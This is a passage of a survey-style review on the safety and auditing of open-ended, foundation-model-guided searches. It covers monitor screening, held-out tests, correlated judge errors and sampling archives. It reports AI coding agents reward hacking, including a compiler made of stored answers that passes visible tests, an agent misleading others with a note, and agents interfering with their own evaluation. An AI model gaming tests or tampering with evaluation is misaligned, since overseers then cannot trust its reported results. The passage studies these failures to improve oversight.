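Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, propose a different impossible combination, in which a society of AI agents keeps evolving, is completely isolated from outside correction and stays as safe as it was. In their model, agents retrain only on text that they have generated themselves. Safe behaviour that happens not to appear in this text gets no reinforcement, so the agents may gradually lose it. Part of the proof is the inequality

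$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

where $\pi^*$ represents human standards of safety, $\Theta_t$ is the state of all the agents at round $t$, and $I$ measures how much information the agents' state contains about those standards. Without outside help, the amount cannot increase. The inequality does allow it to stay the same, for instance if the agents keep an unaltered copy of the original rules and continue to apply them. The argument also applies poorly to most of the searches discussed so far, which leave the language model's weights unchanged. It is most useful as a reason not to isolate a self-training system from human correction.

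### Three opposing views

Sheth and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that groups of agents may regulate themselves, since cooperation often emerges without anyone imposing it. They answer that coordination in a controlled setting does not prove safety over long periods, and that group behaviour can also make failures worse. *TerraLingua* illustrates both the objection and the reply. Its agents wrote rules for sharing resources, but one also set out to mislead the others with a note.

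Another objection is that open-ended methods can make AI safer by finding faults. Researchers have used MAP-Elites to collect many different prompts that make a language model misbehave, then trained the model to resist them. Sheth and colleagues accept this as an important benefit, but reply that the same capacity for discovery can produce failures nobody has tested for. Both effects are possible, and which is larger probably depends on whether the people looking for faults or the people exploiting them have better search methods.

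The last objection is that constraints may not work, or may remove the creativity that makes these systems useful, and that too much caution delays valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want broad limits on development, and that finding risks early could prevent a harsher reaction later. This does not entirely answer the objection. *Pandora's Toolbox* proves that every reliable test rejects some safe systems, so caution can hold back safe systems even when the people applying it make no mistakes. That loss is easier to justify for a search that designs viruses than for one that draws pictures.

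### Constraining a search while it runs

Most practical proposals limit the search or check it repeatedly, rather than judging it once at the start. Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting a search to artifacts within a certain distance of those that people know to be safe. If that safe set is fixed, the search will eventually run out of sufficiently different artifacts to find. If each newly accepted artifact joins the set, the permitted region can gradually expand to include dangerous ones. The choice of distance measure is also critical, because changing a single character in a program can reverse what it does.

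They also propose a *novelty budget*, a limit on how much each artifact may differ from the one before, so that people can keep up. A limit of 0.1 per step still allows a total change of 100 after 1,000 steps if every step goes in the same direction. A budget would therefore work better with a second limit on the distance from the last artifact that people examined thoroughly.

Other rules could apply no matter how the search develops. A designer might forbid certain actions, or have a language model check each artifact against written principles. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that such rules cannot cover every kind of harm.

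For continuous evaluation, they recommend updating safety tests as the system changes and trying to provoke failures in the whole process, not just in one model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that developers should check an agent when it accepts a change and again when it uses what it has learned. Testing only the individual strategies stored in the coding agent's memory might have revealed nothing wrong, since they were about fixing software.

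Reviewers' time is the scarcest resource in overseeing an open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a system that needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. At one minute per result, a person would need over eight years of full-time work to review a million results. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest that inexpensive automatic monitors screen everything and pass on only the suspicious cases. If the monitors flagged 1% of the results, the review would take about a month. But if they missed one in ten dangerous results, the reviewers would never see those results, however carefully they examined the flagged ones.

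The monitors could evolve to keep up with new kinds of artifact. Like the evolving evaluators in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, they would still need checking against fixed tests that the search cannot influence.

Hughes and colleagues want people to be able to guide an open-ended system, not only reject its bad results, and they want the system to alert people to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. They also warn that parts which are safe separately may be unsafe together, and that institutions need to be ready to change rules quickly. They suggest that some failures will be unavoidable but solvable once they occur, so safety measures should improve with each one. This is sensible for failures that people can notice and survive, but limits on what the system can affect have to be in place before the first serious failure.

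## Auditing the results of a search

No test can certify every search in advance, so people also have to check a search's results. They can examine the archive, the winning artifact and any records the program kept.

### Is the result real?

A search keeps whatever scores well, so the score that selected a result is weak evidence that the result is good. An auditor needs a separate score from a held-out test. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared the two scores for AI coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to the core of an operating system. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test could require both in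 one query. The measure is the gap between the shares of tests passed:

$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{held-out}}$$

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with features built separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

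The search that produced the first two compilers used only the visible scores, so it ranked the stored answers above the genuine program. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, as in the database, features that worked separately failed when combined.

All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the held-out ones. The gap between visible and held-out results also tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeded, rose by 27 or 28 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper gives both figures). However, length is only a rough guide to the gap ($R^2$ = 0.21). The models tested included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may have smaller gaps.

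Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an honest attempt can also fail the held-out tests. When the researchers added combinations to the visible tests, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap isn't a sign of quality. The auditor should look at the held-out score first and use the gap to see how misleading the visible score was.

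Held-out tests also need to cover different kinds of use. Development of Claude's C Compiler relied on a suite of more than 900 valid programs. Almost all of the compiler's gap on held-out tests came from invalid programs that it wrongly accepted.

An earlier study, in the appendix of the same paper, tested agents on 43 tasks from KernelBench, which involves speeding up small programs for graphics processors, and ten from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the public score improved without any gain on the private test. Longer searches widened the gap on KernelBench between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a real one, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

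The KernelBench rate may be somewhat inflated, because a kernel counted as reward hacking if it produced no speedup in a whole training program. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, which measurement noise could hide. The fall in reward hacking along the AIDE² lineage suggests that the rate also depends on the agent.

Luck can mislead an auditor even when nothing exploits the score. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) used several methods to search for agent designs that answer competition mathematics questions. Each search picked its winner using only three attempts per question. The winners' accuracy then fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions. A simple majority vote over several answers, which no search had selected, fell by only about 5% and scored higher than all the winners.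 Over ten runs on the original questions, the winning designs also scored lower than first measured.

One recommendation is to report final results on the equivalent of at least 300 questions, with confidence intervals. To save money during the search, a program can test every design briefly and retest only the top fifth more thoroughly. With this procedure, even a very simple search found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

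A held-out test stops being held out once people use it to choose between results. If an auditor tests ten finalists and the researchers publish the one with the best score, that score is again partly luck, and the researchers need fresh questions to measure how well the finalist performs. Auditors should also keep tests and grading records out of the agents' reach, because capable agents sometimes interfere with their own evaluation.

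### Did the model's judgement make the difference?

A search guided by a foundation model can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. The usual check is *ablation*, which means removing or replacing one part of a system and rerunning it with the same budget. An auditor can swap the embedding model, remove the interestingness check or the archive, or replace the foundation model's choices with random ones.

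Kumar and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind when they compared CLIP, DINOv2 and pixels in ASAL, and they concluded that the choice of foundation model does not seem to matter much. This makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of CLIP, but CLIP and DINOv2 could still share a bias, since both learned from large collections of images. The test would be stronger if people compared the resulting sets of simulations without knowing which model had guided each search.

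OMNI-EPIC's ablation of interestingness removed both the request for interesting tasks and the second check. The check rejected only one task in the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, so most of any difference probably came from the request. Removing each part separately would show how much each contributed. For the full system, the ANNECS-OMNI score was identical to the plain ANNECS score, because the model rated every task the agents had learned as interesting. Faldor and colleagues take this as a good sign, but it also means the added criterion excluded no tasks.

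Which method performs better can depend on how long the search runs. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes a search for neural network designs in which reducing the language model's role in planning slowed progress at first but gave better results later. The paper attributes the later improvement to the search no longer being limited by the model's existing preferences. An ablation that stopped early would have favoured the larger planning role. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that the ranking of several evolutionary strategies reversed as the budget grew.

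The most basic ablation removes the evolutionary search. The same model writes many programs independently, and the researchers keep the best. Gideoni and colleagues compared this with ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A version that showed the model some earlier working programs, without favouring the best ones, did so on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual comparisons.

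Evolution does better than prompting alone in some settings. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a language model wrote programs that share out a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method, the evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. An auditor therefore needs this comparison for the specific search being audited.

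An auditor who sees only the final result could also easily credit the search algorithm with people's ideas. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert hints about the likely arrangement. It reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, several methods had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After researchers reformulated the problem by hand, every method they tested reached 0.3482.

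### Do people agree?

Faldor and colleagues asked 50 participants to watch videos of OMNI-EPIC's robot, read the task descriptions and judge whether the robot had succeeded. Their answers matched those of the system's success detector 72.7% of the time.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because some agreement happens by chance. In the run described in detail, the detector counted 16 of the 22 attempted tasks as successes. If the videos came from that run, a viewer who answered "yes" every time would also have agreed on 16 out of 22, or 72.7%. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

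$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If viewers also judged 72.7% of attempts successful, chance agreement would be about 0.60 and kappa about 0.31. The published description doesn't separate the answers into successes and failures, so readers can't calculate the actual kappa.

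The study also tested only whether people agreed about success, and a robot can clearly succeed at a dull task. To test interestingness, auditors could show people pairs of tasks, one that the model had kept and one that it had rejected, and ask which was more worth pursuing. The audit needs rejected tasks because an archive of accepted ones can't show what the model wrongly rejected. Most systems would have to start saving their rejected tasks.

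### Where did it come from?

If a search records each artifact's parents, an auditor can trace an important feature back to the artifact where it first appeared. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* examined the lineage of 500 network designs and found that after a change succeeded, the search often applied similar changes several times in a row.

Lineages are harder to interpret when a language model writes the offspring. In OMNI-EPIC's records, a link between two tasks means that the earlier one was among the examples in the prompt for the later one. The main diagram shows only the example most similar to the new task. A link therefore doesn't show that the model used the earlier task, and the model might have written the new one without it.

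Testing whether a search's result depended on its earlier versions requires an experiment. In a preregistered study, *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran 1,750 searches in which a language model revised a prompt or a short program after seeing its failures. In half of the main conditions, each revision built on the best version so far, and in the others it started again from the original. Building on the best version raised held-out accuracy by an average of 0.238 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also did better than restarting even when the restarted searches saw a summary of every failure and the continuing searches saw only four failures per round.

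This is good evidence that a lineage can accumulate useful knowledge. However, in most of the tasks the model had to discover hidden rules from its failures, which, as Yang and Shi acknowledge, favours methods that accumulate rules. That may be why their result differs from El and colleagues' result for agent designs, where independent attempts did at least as well. The experiment also doesn't show exactly why inheritance helps, because inheritance preserves earlier fixes but also changes which failures the model encounters next and lets it solve the problem in stages.

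Reading the logs can help an auditor find an explanation to test. Yang and Shi's method sorted bank customers' questions with an accuracy of 0.372, compared with 0.664 for a rival system, GEPA. The logs showed that early revisions had changed only the formatting, while GEPA's prompt included an instruction to copy facts from the feedback. Adding that instruction in one sentence raised their method's accuracy to 0.856, but slightly reduced accuracy on a different task. Without this follow-up experiment, a reader could have attributed GEPA's lead to its more complex algorithm.

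Repeat runs show whether a result is typical. Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC five times from the same three starting tasks and got quite different environments. They take this to suggest that the starting tasks have little influence, but testing that would require changing the tasks between runs.

Repetition can also expose rare faults. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, additional runs produced a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result because of a flaw in the code that checked the answers. A few repeats may not be enough to find such a fault, since one that appears in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of ten. Repeats also share the same prompt, model and score, so they will not reveal an error that affects every run equally.

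### Is it new?

To check whether an artifact is new, auditors have to look for earlier examples. They should search by what the artifact does as well as by its name, because a language model can give a familiar idea a new name. For the Lenia patterns that ASAL found, an obvious comparison is the output of LeniaBreeder, an earlier project that used MAP-Elites to look for Lenia organisms.

Comparing a model's training cutoff with the date a result was released can rule out some kinds of recall. The models that Gideoni and colleagues used for the mathematical problems had a training cutoff of January 2025, several months before the release of AlphaEvolve, the system whose results the researchers were trying to match. The models therefore could not have memorised those results, though they could still have drawn on older mathematics.

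A failed search for precedents, like the one Faldor and colleagues did online, is only as informative as the search is thorough. Auditors could measure this by including some artifacts that they know to be derivative. Suppose the searchers find precedents for 60% of these, and that about half of all artifacts have a precedent. After a failed search, the chance that a precedent exists is still

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5}\approx 29\%$$

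### How many results to inspect

Nobody can carefully examine everything in a large archive, so auditors usually take a sample. Suppose they inspect 300 random items from an archive of 2,000 and find no faults. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, the chance of finding none is about $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.01. The auditors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. The archive could still contain up to about 20 faulty items, or 18 if the calculation accounts for never drawing the same item twice.

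The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every fault in the items they check. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 40 items.

Random sampling works well for common faults. If 10% of an archive consists of patterns that fool the measures, as in some of the Picbreeder runs, 30 random images will include at least one about 96% of the time. But open-ended searches look for rare outliers, and a random sample will probably miss them. In an archive of 2,000 items, a sample of 300 has only a 15% chance of including any particular item, and auditors would have to inspect 1,900 to raise that chance to 95%. If the archive contains five dangerous artifacts, the sample of 300 will miss all five about 44% of the time.

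An alternative is to sample by distance, where the program starts with one item and repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything it has already picked. Yang and Shi used this method to choose a varied set of failures to show to their model. Suppose 1,999 items lie between 0 and 1 on a line and one lies at 10. If the program starts with one of the 1,999, it picks the outlier next. Two random picks would include the outlier about once in 1,000 tries.

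| | Random sample | Sample by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates how common a fault is | Yes | No |
| Finds isolated oddities | Rarely | Quickly, if the distance measure registers them |
| Finds faulty items that look ordinary | In proportion to their number | Mostly by luck |

Distance sampling can waste effort on meaningless outliers. It can also miss serious faults in items that look ordinary, such as the faulty success test in OMNI-EPIC's wall-climbing task. If the auditors use the same embeddings as the search did, they will also miss whatever those embeddings don't capture.

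A mixed sample is probably best. The auditors could choose 200 items at random and 100 by distance, using embeddings from a different model. If the random part contained no faults, the true fault rate would probably be below 1.5%, or 30 of 2,000 items. The auditors should also inspect the highest-scoring items, because selection tends to concentrate scoring errors there.

### Can one model audit another?

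A second model can check far more items than people can, but it helps only if its errors differ from those of the model that did the scoring. Suppose each model wrongly approves a share $p$ of the faulty items, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. The share that both approve is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checks each wrongly approve 10% of faulty items and their errors are independent, 1% of faulty items pass both. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, that rises to 3.25%.

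That correlation is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured about 0.25 for pairs of models judging the same claims. Both models wrongly accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Reading the verdicts from the models' internal numbers instead of their written answers reduced this to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

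*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. A judge that shares a model's wrong belief marks the wrong answer as correct. The Picbreeder experiment had this weakness, because one model both selected and captioned the images. OMNI-EPIC's design is somewhat better, because Claude 3 Opus proposed the tasks and GPT-4o did the second interestingness check.

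Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independent errors, however. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more alike as their abilities improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel of judges can't by itself expose an error that all its members endorse.

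Self-criticism is the least independent check. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, some agents reviewed their own work for reward hacking whenever their public score improved. With this review, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

Auditors can measure shared errors by having people check a random sample that includes items both models approved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of judge and judged model against known answers in this way. Where possible, auditors should also measure outcomes directly, such as whether a robot crosses a bridge or a compiled program runs. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work with images, calls for such independent outcomes when a system revises its own evaluator, because a higher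 score may then reflect only the change in the evaluator.
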